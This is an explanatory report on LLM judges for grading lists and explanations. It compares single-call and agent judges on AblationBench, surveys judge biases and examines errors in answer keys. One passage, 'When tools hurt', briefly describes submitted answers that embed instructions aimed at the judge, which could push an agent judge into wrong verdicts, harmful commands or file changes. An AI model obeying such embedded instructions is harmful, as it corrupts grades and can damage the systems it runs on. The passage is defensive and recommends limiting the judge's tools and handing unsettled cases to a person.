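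The rules are precise, but applying them can take specialist knowledge. The prompt for the single-call judge includes a worked example about estimating human poses from images. Both sides replace the predicted body shape, one with "mean shape parameters" and the other with parameters of zero, and the example labels this as no match. But in SMPL, the body model these experiments use, parameters of zero produce the average body, so the two options are arguably the same. The example may lead the judge to reject a match that the criteria allow.

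Reviews are free text and often leave out details, so ReviewerAblation has looser criteria. The part of the method must match, but the action and replacement matter only if the reviewer specified them. The judge marks each proposal true or false without naming the suggestion it matches, so its verdicts can't show whether two accepted proposals match the same suggestion.

#### Side A and Side B

The AuthorAblation judge receives the two lists as "Side A" and "Side B" and isn't told which one came from the paper, which makes it harder to favour the paper's list because of its source. Abramovich and Chechik also shuffle the input so that its order reveals less about the source. Some clues remain. For example, a list of exactly five ablations is probably the model's, because models tend to use up their quota.

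The judge must match ablations in both directions, naming the match for every ablation on each side or giving "null" if there is none.

### One grading run from start to finish

The single-call judge receives the criteria and both lists, writes out its reasoning and returns the matches. The agent judge does the same job inside SWE-agent, a framework originally built for software engineering, which lets a language model type commands on a Linux system. Grading one AuthorAblation answer goes like this:

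1. The agent receives the paper's title and abstract, the matching criteria and the two lists. It starts in an empty folder.
2. It runs a command that creates a results file.
3. It goes through the ablations on Side A, looks for matches on Side B and enters their names in the file. It then does the same from Side B. In each turn it writes a short thought, issues exactly one command and waits for the output.
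4. It runs a "submit" command, which checks the format of the file.
5. The matches in the file determine the answer's precision, recall and F1.

SWE-agent keeps the last five outputs in full and shortens older ones to save space. According to the prompt, all the necessary information is in the text, and the agent only needs to create and edit the results file. The agent can therefore take more steps than the single-call judge but has no additional evidence.

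ReviewerAblation gives the single-call judge the whole submission in its prompt, while the agent has to open the submission from a folder to read it.

### The agent was not better

To test the judges, Abramovich and Chechik built JudgeEval, a set of 63 AuthorAblation plans and 60 ReviewerAblation plans with matches labeled by people. Here precision is the share of a judge's matches that people also marked, and recall is the share of people's matches that the judge found.

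The latest results cover GPT-5.4, o3-mini, GPT-OSS-120B, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B. The averages in the table come from each model's published score.

| Task and judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AuthorAblation** | | | | |
| Single call, average of five models | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Agent, average of five models | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Single call, majority vote | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
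| Agent, majority vote | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| **ReviewerAblation** | | | | |
| Single call, average of five models | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Agent, average of five models | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Single call, majority vote | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Agent, majority vote | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

When both used the same model, the single-call grader had a higher kappa than the agent in eight of ten comparisons. This is only weak evidence that agents are worse, because the comparisons reuse the same plans and many of the gaps are small. It does suggest that extra steps help little when they add no evidence. Both types of grader also agree with people less than the *ListQA* judge does (kappa 0.79), which is unsurprising because deciding whether two experiments are the same is harder than matching names and dates.

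The agents' clearest weakness was low recall on ReviewerAblation. The setup may partly explain this. The command that creates the results file marks every proposal "false", and the agent has to change the ones that match, so any proposal it skips or doesn't reach is rejected by default. The agents may also have consulted the submission too little, whereas the single-call judge always had it in its prompt.

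More tools would not have fixed many of the single-call judge's mistakes. On AuthorAblation, about half of o3-mini's errors were valid matches that it missed even though it had both descriptions. GPT-OSS-120B more often matched ablations that were worded alike but meant different things.

#### Voting and cost

A majority vote improved the single-call judge a good deal on AuthorAblation but hardly at all on ReviewerAblation, where Qwen3.5 alone did better (a kappa of 0.63). An earlier version of the paper used GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose majority vote had an overall kappa of 0.57, about the same as o3-mini alone. Abramovich and Chechik still chose the three-model vote of single-call judges to grade the benchmark, because it limits the influence of any one model's biases, such as a preference for its own answers.

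That earlier version also gives costs per graded plan, along with results averaged over the two tasks.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call, individual models | 0.69–0.76 | 0.74–0.86 | 0.68–0.78 | $0.04–0.06 |
| Agent, individual models | 0.72–0.78 | 0.78–0.82 | 0.71–0.77 | $0.07–0.12 |
| Single call, vote of three | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.76 | $0.14 |
| Agent, vote of three | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 | $0.29 |

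Three single calls cost only slightly more than one run of the more expensive agents. At these prices, grading one model on all 362 test papers would cost about $51 with the single-call vote and $105 with the agent vote. Either is affordable for a one-off evaluation, but the difference adds up if a developer grades thousands of answers a day.

### Other comparisons of simple and complex graders

You et al. compared five agentic judges with three models trained to reason before choosing between two responses, and found no consistent advantage for the agentic judges. On RM-Bench, which includes responses with subtle errors, the agentic TIR-Judge scored 83.7%, the non-agentic models 70% to 74%, and the other four agentic judges 50% to 67%. On JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct, TIR-Judge scored 66.7% and the best non-agentic model 67.7%.

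These results don't isolate the effect of working as an agent, because the judges also differ in underlying model and training. Choosing the better of two responses is also a different task from matching a list to a reference. You et al. themselves argue that such tests only partly capture how well a judge seeks out evidence.

Extra structure can also fail to help when the grader has no tools. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, compared five grading methods on four expert-graded benchmarks, using five language models. The simplest method, which gives the model a single rubric, reduced the average error most consistently, by 9 to 25 percentage points. Splitting the criteria into separate judgments did worse. Working through a list of items sometimes helped with smaller models or tasks with many criteria, but it did not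 help overall.

This finding applies only indirectly to set-valued answers, because the graders in the RAND study had no reference answer and none was an agent with tools. Splitting a vague notion such as quality into parts may add noise, but a reference set already consists of separate items. The study is still a good reason to test a simple judge first and to add steps only if they bring its grades closer to human grades.

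### When tools help

Tools are most useful when the correct verdict depends on something outside the text. An agent can run submitted code, query a database or open the file an answer cites. Unlike a fixed test suite, it can write a new test for a claim nobody anticipated, such as one about the bill for three overdue books.

Often the same fact matters for every answer. If the library's designers aren't sure whether the ban on renewing reserved books also covers DVDs, an agent can test this once and they can add the result to the reference. A single-call judge can then grade every answer against it. This takes less compute than having an agent repeat the test for each answer, and it applies the same standard to every model. It is best to reserve tool use during grading for claims that differ from one answer to the next.

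### When tools hurt

An agent with tools may try to solve the task again when it only needs to compare the answer with the reference. Suppose a model correctly reports that the loan period fell from 21 days to 14. The agent tests this with a loan returned on day 10, which is on time under both limits. It wrongly concludes that nothing changed and rejects the answer.

An agent can also misread what it finds. The engineer's notes might describe a change to rule 7 that the library planned but never made. An agent that reads the notes could accept rule 7 as correct, while a judge with only the reference would have rejected it. This is one reason to keep source documents away from a judge that is only meant to match answers to the reference. You et al. warn that such mistakes can be hard to notice, because a verdict with a long trail of evidence looks well supported even if an early step was wrong.

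Departing from the reference can make scores inconsistent even when the agent is right. Suppose rule 7 changed and the library's designers missed it. One agent run might test rule 7 and accept the item while another doesn't test it and rejects the item, so two models that gave the same answer get different scores. It is better for the agent to grade by the reference and report the conflict separately. If the designers confirm that rule 7 changed, they can correct the reference and regrade every answer.

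A submitted answer can also interfere with grading in more ways when the judge has tools. The answer may contain instructions for the judge. A single-call judge that follows them returns a wrong verdict, but an agent might also run a harmful command or alter files that affect later grades. You et al. recommend strictly limiting what the judge can do and having a person take over when automated grading can't settle a case safely.

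### Variation and reproducibility

Running the same judge twice can give different results, although the single-call judge in *ListQA* was very stable. Abramovich and Chechik report no repeated runs of either judge, so their results don't show whether the agent is less stable. The agent has more chances to vary, because a different command early on changes what it reads next.

Changes to a judge's setup can affect its score more than chance does. In the first version of *AblationBench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best single-call judge, with an F1 of 0.75, and Abramovich and Chechik chose it to grade the benchmark. In the next version, its F1 was 0.68, the lowest of the three models, while o3-mini's rose from 0.72 to 0.78, the highest. As an agent, o3-mini improved even more, from about 0.61 to 0.74. The later version describes giving each judge a worked example, which may explain some of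 these shifts. A comparison between an agent and a single call can therefore depend heavily on how much work went into each prompt.

To reproduce an agent's grades, a researcher needs the prompt, the name of the model, the same tools and files, and a saved copy of any web page the agent consulted. A full log of commands and outputs lets the researcher check whether a disputed verdict came from the evidence or from the agent's reading of it.

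## Errors that LLM graders make

An LLM judge can accept wrong answers or reject correct ones, and two judges with the same accuracy can differ in which mistake they make. Most studies of these errors use judges that grade in a single call, but agent judges run on the same models and can make the same mistakes.

### Accepting vague or partly right answers

A judge can mistake a vague or partly right answer for a match because it has something in common with the reference. Judges sometimes even accept answers with no content. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026), which examined a benchmark for long-term memory, found that the judge accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong answers.

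Sometimes the judge's instructions cause the leniency. The judge prompt in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) tells GPT-4o to mark an answer correct if any part of it agrees with the correct answer. Under that rule, "renewals are more restricted than before" would pass as an explanation of the library's rule 9. Two of the researchers graded 235 responses and agreed with the judge on 90.2% and 86.0% of them. But they used the judge's criteria, as the human graders for *ListQA* did, so their agreement doesn't show that the instruction was strict enough.

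If a judge gives a probability that an answer is correct, a stricter cut-off will reduce false accepts. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) tests this with four judges on PopQA, a set of factual questions. At the default cut-off, the judges accepted between 18% and 55% of the wrong answers. Three of them needed cut-offs between 0.97 and 0.998 to accept only 35% of all answers.

If a judge's cut-off is so strict that it accepts fewer answers than are right, it must reject some right answers. When a share ρ of the answers is right and the judge accepts a smaller share A, it rejects at least 1 − A/ρ of the right ones. For example, if half the answers are right and the judge accepts 35% of all answers, it rejects at least 30% of the right ones, however well it ranks the answers.

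Some judges are too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, the judge rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted but accepted only 3% of the answers that people rejected. Some of the answers it wrongly rejected agreed with the reference but were less specific.

### How the prompt and the model change the errors

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared 60 judge designs, combining ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. For each of 600 difficult questions, the judge was given the correct answer and Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer, and decided whether Gemini was right. The shortest prompt contained only the basic instruction. The middle one added detail and four examples, and the longest added grading principles, a reasoning procedure and more examples.

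Leniency here is the share of a judge's errors that are false accepts, so a leniency of 81% doesn't mean that the judge accepts 81% of wrong answers. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the reported leniency and error counts, out of 12,000 verdicts per prompt.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Accuracy on ambiguous items | Leniency | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
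| Short | 96.6% | 61.8% | 81.3% | 330 | 76 |
| Medium | 96.8% | 65.0% | 73.3% | 283 | 103 |
| Long | 96.0% | 66.3% | 52.4% | 249 | 226 |

The longest prompt reduced false accepts by a quarter but tripled false rejects. Leniency fell mainly because the judges rejected more correct answers.

Some of those false rejects may not be errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff hand-labelled only the 47 ambiguous items and treated the majority verdict as correct where at least 90% of the designs agreed. If a strict judge rightly rejected an answer that nearly all the others had passed, the study counted its verdict as an error. Most of the longest prompt's extra false rejects came from items like these, with a small dissenting minority. On the hand-labelled items, the longest prompt helped, cutting false accepts from 297 to 229 while raising false rejects only from 62 to 87.

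This labelling method also inflates accuracy. All 60 designs gave the same verdict on 429 items, and the method counted that verdict as correct each time, even if the designs all made the same mistake. The ambiguous items make up 8% of the benchmark but account for 79% of the recorded errors.

Changing the model had a larger effect than changing the prompt. Leniency ranged from 41% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and two designs that differed only in the model disagreed on 36.5% of the ambiguous items. Reasoning effort had almost no effect on accuracy or leniency.

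### Missing differences of degree

An explanation can identify the right change but overstate it. For rule 9, "readers can no longer renew books" leaves out the condition. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges notice such differences. They point out that researchers usually check only whether a judge's verdict stays the same when an edit leaves the meaning unchanged. A judge that always gives the same verdict would pass that check.

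They took scientific claims and made small edits of three kinds:

- **Scope edits** make a claim cover more cases, for example by changing "in this basin" to "in all basins".
- **Strength edits** make the claim more definite without adding cases. They remove a hedge such as "may", add a word such as "substantially" or delete the conditions under which the researchers observed the effect.
- **Harmless edits** change only the formatting, tone or word order.

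One model wrote the edits, and a model from a different family checked that only the intended feature had changed. Three people who didn't know which version was the original then judged whether the edited sentence claimed more than the evidence supported. They confirmed 246 of the 288 scope and strength edits. Two other types of harmless edit, which lengthened the sentence, were excluded because the three people disagreed too often about whether the added words changed the claim.

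Seven judges from other model families scored how well each claim fitted its evidence. Chen and colleagues turned the scores into verdicts with a separate cut-off for each judge, chosen so that at least 90% of harmless edits left the verdict unchanged. The table shows how often each edit changed the verdict, averaged over the judges.

| Edit | Kind | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier | Scope | 44.5% |
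| Extension to a related area | Scope | 44.5% |
| One observation restated as a general property | Scope | 35.8% |
| Wider population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Condition removed | Strength | 37.9% |
| Intensifier added | Strength | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | Strength | 21.0% |
| Formatting, tone or word order | Harmless | 5.5% |

The seven judges missed most of the edits that mattered, noticing 38.3% of scope edits and 26.2% of strength edits. All seven did worse on strength edits. The 12-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval 5 to 19 points), but the two groups overlap. The judges noticed a missing condition more often than they noticed a wider population.

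Most of the seven judges are small or cheap models. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56% of the edits, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, detected 9%. Their task was also harder than grading with a reference explanation, where a judge can find a missing condition by comparing the answer with the reference. The results therefore show which differences are easy to miss but don't give an error rate for grading explanations.

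#### Why public label sets hid the problem

Researchers usually validate judges on public sets of paired answers, where a label marks the better answer in each pair. Chen and colleagues trained simple programs to predict these labels from surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. Guessing would be right half the time, but the programs were right on 67.4% of pairs in MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes on chatbot answers, on 62.4% in RewardBench and on 54.7% in RM-Bench. Some of a judge's agreement with these labels can therefore come from surface features rather than from understanding the answers.

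To keep length from revealing which answer was better, RewardBench required the better answer to be no longer than the worse one. As a result, always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time.

Surface clues can explain only part of the problem, especially for RM-Bench, where the program barely beat guessing. A simpler reason is that none of these sets marks which pairs differ by a single change of scope or strength, so even a judge's complete results would not show whether it misses such changes.

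A rubric with a question about each part of the explanation may help. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, concludes that a task-specific rubric does more than anything else to bring automatic grades closer to human ones. This conclusion is about agreement in general, so it is uncertain how much a rubric helps with changes of strength.

### Rewarding length and formatting

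LLM judges are trained on human writing and human ratings, in which long, tidy answers are often good. They may therefore score long or tidy answers higher even when the length or tidiness adds nothing. Estimates of how large the effect of length is differ between two studies from 2026.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of answers from MT-Bench. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was about 0.01 or less. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used 50 pairs in which one answer was the other padded to nearly three times its length, so a fair judge would call a tie. The table shows the share of pairs in which each judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter. The last column shows the share in which it chose an answer formatted with headings and bullet points minus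 the share in which it chose plain prose with the same content.

| Judge | Preference for longer answer | Preference for formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3, but only Soumik's found that they strongly preferred longer answers. One answer in an ordinary pair is usually better, and this difference in quality may hide a preference for length that appears when the answers differ only in length. When Soumik cut answers short so that the longer one was also more complete, all five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

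Formatting had a larger effect than length for most judges. Two people compared 30 of the formatted pairs and chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average. Every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

The best remedy that Soumik tested combines a rubric with step-by-step reasoning and runs the judge twice, with the answers in opposite orders. It raised agreement with human preferences by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and by less for the other models. These gains don't show how much of the formatting preference remained. When grading lists, a program can remove the formatting before the judge sees the items.

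### Favouring the judge's own model family

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether LLM judges favour their own answers even when a program can verify the grading criteria. Some criteria were writing instructions, such as using no commas, and others were tests that a piece of code must pass. Twelve models produced answers and judged them, one criterion at a time.

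To measure self-preference, the study counted how often each judge passed criteria that an answer had failed. It then divided the judge's rate for its own answers by its rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, even if the judge is lenient, as long as it is equally lenient towards all models.

On the writing instructions, the ratio was 1.30 for Qwen 3 235B and 1.47 for GPT-5, but GPT-5 made so few errors that its ratio could be due to chance. The effect was much larger on code, where the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 still got 97% of its verdicts on code right, so its ratio of 20 reflects a very low error rate on other models' code as well as leniency towards its own.

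LLM judges give answers from their own model family higher scores than they deserve. This may be partly because related models make the same mistakes, since a model that misreads a task when it writes the code may misread it in the same way when it grades. But Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference is related to how well a judge recognises its own outputs. In the design-choices study, the answers came from a Gemini model and the most lenient judge was another Gemini model, but without answers from other models nobody can tell whether family preference was the cause.

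Pombal and colleagues tested a majority vote of five judges from different families. On the writing instructions, the vote was at least as accurate as each member and showed less self-preference, though some remained. *AblationBench* uses a vote of three models for the same reason. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that averaging cannot remove a mistake that all the judges make, so five judges that each overlook a missing condition will still pass the explanation.

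### Sensitivity to order

A judge choosing between two answers may favour the one in a particular position. Norman and colleagues showed judges every pair in both orders and measured how far each judge's rate of choosing the first answer was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. The last two were also among the most consistent judges when they graded the same pairs again, so repeating the grading in the same order won't reveal this error.

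The order in which a prompt lists the possible scores can affect an LLM judge's choice, even when it sees only one answer. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six models score texts from 1 to 5 and rotated the order of the score descriptions. Each score appeared equally often in each position, so an unbiased judge would choose each position about 20% of the time. On one set of summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, and GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no bias.

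For five of the six models, the bias was weakest with three or five options and stronger with two or nine, so a yes-or-no scale does not avoid it. The order of the criteria also changed the scores when one prompt covered several, as a rubric for the parts of a change might.

Xu and colleagues tested averaging the scores from several random orders. For the judges that benefited, averaging over three orders improved agreement with people about two thirds as much as averaging over ten. Averaging helped little when a judge had little bias, so it makes sense to test for order effects before paying for the extra calls. When a judge compares whole lists, as in *AblationBench*, the items need to be shuffled as well.

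### Grading with and without a correct reference

A judge without a reference answer has to work out the correct answer itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions with corrected reference answers. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and experts graded the 1,200 answers, failing any that contained a mistake.

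Five of the models then acted as judges. Each graded the answers with no reference, with a reference it had written itself, and with a human-written one. The table shows how closely three of the judges agreed with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement). It lists questions the judge had answered correctly separately from those it had got wrong.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
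|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | Right | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

On questions they couldn't answer themselves, the judges graded little better than chance without a human reference but did well with one. The reference also reduced, but didn't eliminate, the judges' extra leniency towards their own answers.

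LLM judges need a correct reference answer, but a model can write it if experts check it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, average kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own references after experts had confirmed them. It fell to 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had altered to be subtly wrong, which led judges to reject correct answers.

These judges date from 2024, and newer models can answer more questions themselves. But a judge that grades changes to a specific system, such as the library's, will always need a reference or access to the system.

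### Overriding the reference

An LLM judge may grade by what it learned in training, even when it is given a reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges by replacing reference answers with false ones. If the false reference named Jens Lehmann as the goalkeeper, for example, the judge should have passed an answer that named Lehmann and failed one that named the real goalkeeper.

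The replacement was either a random answer of the same type or a plausible alternative. The table shows accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, before and after the swap.

| Judge | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

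Accuracy fell most on answers that matched the false reference, because the judges often marked those answers wrong. The drop nearly disappeared when the new reference matched the answer the judge would have given itself, so the judges understood the task but did not follow references that contradicted their own answers. The problem was worse for well-known people and for facts that never change.

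Changing the prompt helped only partly. A more direct instruction reduced GPT-4o's drop for random replacements from 49 points to 34. Asking it to reason step by step increased that drop to 66 points, although it helped slightly with plausible replacements. Using a newer model helped much more, as GPT-5 lost at most about two points on this dataset.

A judge is most likely to override the reference answer when the correct answer sounds wrong. Suppose a library's new rule made fines smaller the later a reader returned a book. A judge that relied on how libraries usually work might reject a correct explanation, and benchmarks that invent rules to prevent guessing contain many such cases. Sometimes a judge overrules a reference that is wrong, as Krumdick and colleagues observed, but scores then depend on what each judge knows.

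### Which errors matter most for sets of changes

A judge that compares one explanation with one reference doesn't choose between two answers, so some of the biases above may have less effect. The greater risk is that it accepts an explanation with the right subject but a wrong or missing detail, because the explanation closely resembles the reference. Self-preference matters most when the benchmark ranks models from the judge's family against others.

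One lenient verdict can turn a partial answer into a full match. Suppose the correct answer is rules 2, 5 and 9, and a model names all three and explains the first two correctly, but leaves the condition out of rule 9. If each item needs a complete explanation, the answer should score 0 under exact match and 0.67 under F1. If the judge passes rule 9, both scores become 1, so the mistake raises exact match by three times as much as F1.

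A judge that accepts wrong explanations can change which model wins over many answers. Suppose two models always name the right three rules but sometimes explain them wrongly. The judge accepts each wrong explanation independently with probability 30%, and never rejects a right one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no wrong explanation | 40% | 45% |
| Answers with one | 40% | 0% |
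| Answers with two | 20% | 55% |
| **True exact match** | 40% | 45% |
| **Exact match from the judge** | 54% | 50% |
| **True F1** | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| **F1 from the judge** | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Model B gives more perfect answers, but the judge ranks model A first on exact match. An answer with one wrong explanation has a 30% chance of passing as perfect, compared with 9% for an answer with two, so the judge's leniency helps model A, which has more answers with just one wrong explanation. The judge's errors also inflate both models' F1 scores, but they don't change which model ranks higher.

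## Errors and gaps in the reference answers

Real reference sets, or answer keys, contain mistakes, although most of the examples so far assume they don't. Sets are especially prone to error because every member has to be right and none may be missing. If each item in an eight-item key independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the key contains an error is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. For a 30-item key, it is 26%.

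A perfect answer fails exact set match whenever the answer key has an error, so a perfect model would score only about 92% on these eight-item questions. The same model would average 0.99 under F1, because a key with one wrong item in place of a right one lowers a perfect answer's score by only 0.125.

A key can also omit a correct item, as when the library's designers overlook a change to rule 7. A model that finds all four changes then gets an exact-match score of 0 and an F1 of 0.86, while one that finds only the other three gets full marks.

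Answer keys can also go out of date. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran point out that every item on a list has to stay true, so longer lists are more likely to become outdated. Their questions therefore specify a period where needed, for example by asking which branches a café chain opened from 2000 to 2024.

### The corrections to MMLongBench-Doc

MMLongBench-Doc is a 2024 benchmark with 1,082 questions about 135 long PDFs, including financial reports, academic papers and brochures. Zhang (2026) corrected 106 of its annotations (the recorded questions, answers and supporting details) in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*.

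| Defect | Corrections |
|---|---|
| The recorded answer is wrong | 26 |
| The question is faulty, for example because it names the wrong year | 19 |
| The question has two reasonable readings, but the answer fits only one | 19 |
| The answer omits some members or an equally correct form | 16 |
| The key says "Not answerable", but the document contains the answer | 14 |
| The benchmark supplies the wrong document | 10 |
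| The key gives an answer that the document does not support | 2 |

Some mistakes came from misreading tables. One annotator counted 17 entries in a troubleshooting table that has 15, because some cells took up more than one line. Another recorded a 60.3% change in Amazon's return allowance without the minus sign.

Zhang changed the question in 38 cases. One was about a company's "total debt", which could include or exclude leases and short-term loans. Zhang first reworded this to "all debt plus all lease liabilities", which made it clear that leases counted but made it unclear whether to count $41 million of loans that appeared only in a note. The final version names the exact lines of the balance sheet.

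#### Why strong systems lose most

A wrong key lowers a model's score only when the model answers correctly, so key errors account for a larger share of apparent mistakes as models improve. If 10% of keys are wrong and no model's answer ever matches a wrong key, a model that is right 40% of the time loses four points, and key errors account for only 6% of its apparent mistakes. A model that is right 95% of the time loses 9.5 points, and key errors account for about two thirds of its apparent mistakes.

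*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in six physics benchmarks with single answers. Physicists attributed 194 of 308 errors to the benchmark, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model. When they excluded 86 of the 202 questions in one benchmark, HLE-Physics, as defective, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

For four of the six benchmarks, including HLE-Physics, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. Removing such questions raises the model's score whether or not they are defective, so the size of the gain depends on the physicists' judgments. The physicists also could not find wrong reference answers that the model happened to match.

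#### A judge that never reads the document

The original MMLongBench-Doc used GPT-4o to extract a short answer from each response, then compared it with the reference answer as a string. This marked "1,358,000" wrong when the reference answer was "1358000". Zhang reports that string matching penalized lists and free text most, which distorted both the scores and the ranking of systems. Six questions could not be scored because their reference answers did not fit the required format.

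Zhang replaced the string comparison with an LLM judge. The judge receives the question, the reference, the expected format, the full response and an instruction to treat the reference as correct. It ignores differences in wording, units and order, but still gives no credit for a list with missing or extra members.

The judge never receives the PDF because, according to Zhang, it might fail to read a scanned page and then mark a correct answer as made up. But a judge that follows its instructions will grade against the answer key even where the key is wrong, so a better judge can't replace the corrections. The same system scores higher on the new version, and the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

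### When "none" should count as correct

About a fifth of the questions are deliberately unanswerable, to catch systems that invent answers. But the annotators were inconsistent when a question asked about things that don't appear in a document. Among 287 questions beginning "how many", they recorded 0 for 14 and "Not answerable" for 56, even though some questions in the two groups have almost the same form. For one brochure, the reference answers give 0 for both dogs and cats but "Not answerable" for people with sunglasses. A system that always says "none" or always declines to answer will therefore fail some of these questions.

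Zhang's test for widening a key, so that it accepts both answers, depends on what is missing. If the place to look exists and the thing is verifiably absent from it, "none" is a correct reading of the document. A street photograph that shows three cars and a truck, for example, supports the answer that it contains no bicycles. In four other cases, "none" claims too much:

| Case | Example |
|---|---|
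| The place to look is missing | A question about pages 400–640 of a shorter document |
| The document never mentions the subject | A question about Beijing in a survey of Nepal |
| The question asks what is absent from an unlimited range | Which signal icons do not appear in the status bar |
| The set is smaller than the question implies, but not empty | A request for "another two companies" when there is one |

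Zhang applied the test to all 208 "Not answerable" keys and widened 14. Reviewers had twice accepted an empty set for the request for two companies before a program found the one company that qualified. Zhang therefore recommends using a program to confirm that a set is empty before widening its key. Otherwise the key may accept a wrong answer indefinitely without anyone noticing.

The same test works for the library. If someone asks which rules changed in March, a complete log with no changes for that month supports the answer "none", but a missing log does not.

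#### What the audit leaves unknown

Zhang made the 106 corrections mainly by checking questions that one system had answered confidently and scored zero on. This is an efficient way to find errors, but the questions aren't a random sample, so the corrections don't give an error rate for the benchmark. If the corrections are all right, about 10% of the original annotations had defects, and the full figure could be higher. The search would have missed errors that the system happened to reproduce, so the corrected benchmark may also favour that system.

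The audit was least complete for questions that ask for a count or a list, which make up a third of the corrected benchmark. In about 95 of them, a capable system's answer differs from the key and Zhang could not prove the key wrong. The error rate is therefore most uncertain for set-valued answers.

### When the reference is a published explanation

A reference explanation can be wrong in less obvious ways than a list, because it is often one research team's interpretation. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 investigate how language models perform six tasks. For each task, earlier researchers had identified the components involved, mostly attention heads, which move information between words. They had also grouped these components by function and described each group. The agent ran its own experiments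 and explained what each component did. A judge, GPT-5, then matched each explanation to a published description.

Some mismatches raised doubts about the published descriptions. Earlier researchers had labelled one component a "previous-token head", which should attend mainly to the token (a word or word fragment) just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, and when Haklay and colleagues tested the component on 150 new texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. In another task, they ran three tests on 500 examples and found that several components did not behave as described. The metric counts a mismatch as the agent's error even if the agent is right.

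Some matches with the reference answers are also doubtful, because the agent may have memorised the published result. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about one well-known task without giving it any experimental results, it listed the components and their published functions from memory. The judge also showed signs of familiarity with the paper that reported them. Such memorisation is easy to miss, because the agent never mentioned recognising the task and usually didn't use the paper's terms.

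One test of how much the agent relied on memory mixed increasing amounts of random noise into its experimental results. Its accuracy barely changed at moderate noise levels but fell sharply once noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory alone can't explain its performance. The stable accuracy at lower noise levels could come from memory or from patterns that were still visible through the noise.

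The judge could also get some matches right by chance. One of the six tasks has only two published descriptions, so random matching there would be right about half the time.

Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no reference explanation. If two attention heads have the same function, swapping them should barely change the model's output. On this measure, the published groups scored higher than random ones in all five tasks tested, although one score was only 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1. The check can cast doubt on a group, but it can't show whether the group's description is right.

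### Correct answers missing from the key

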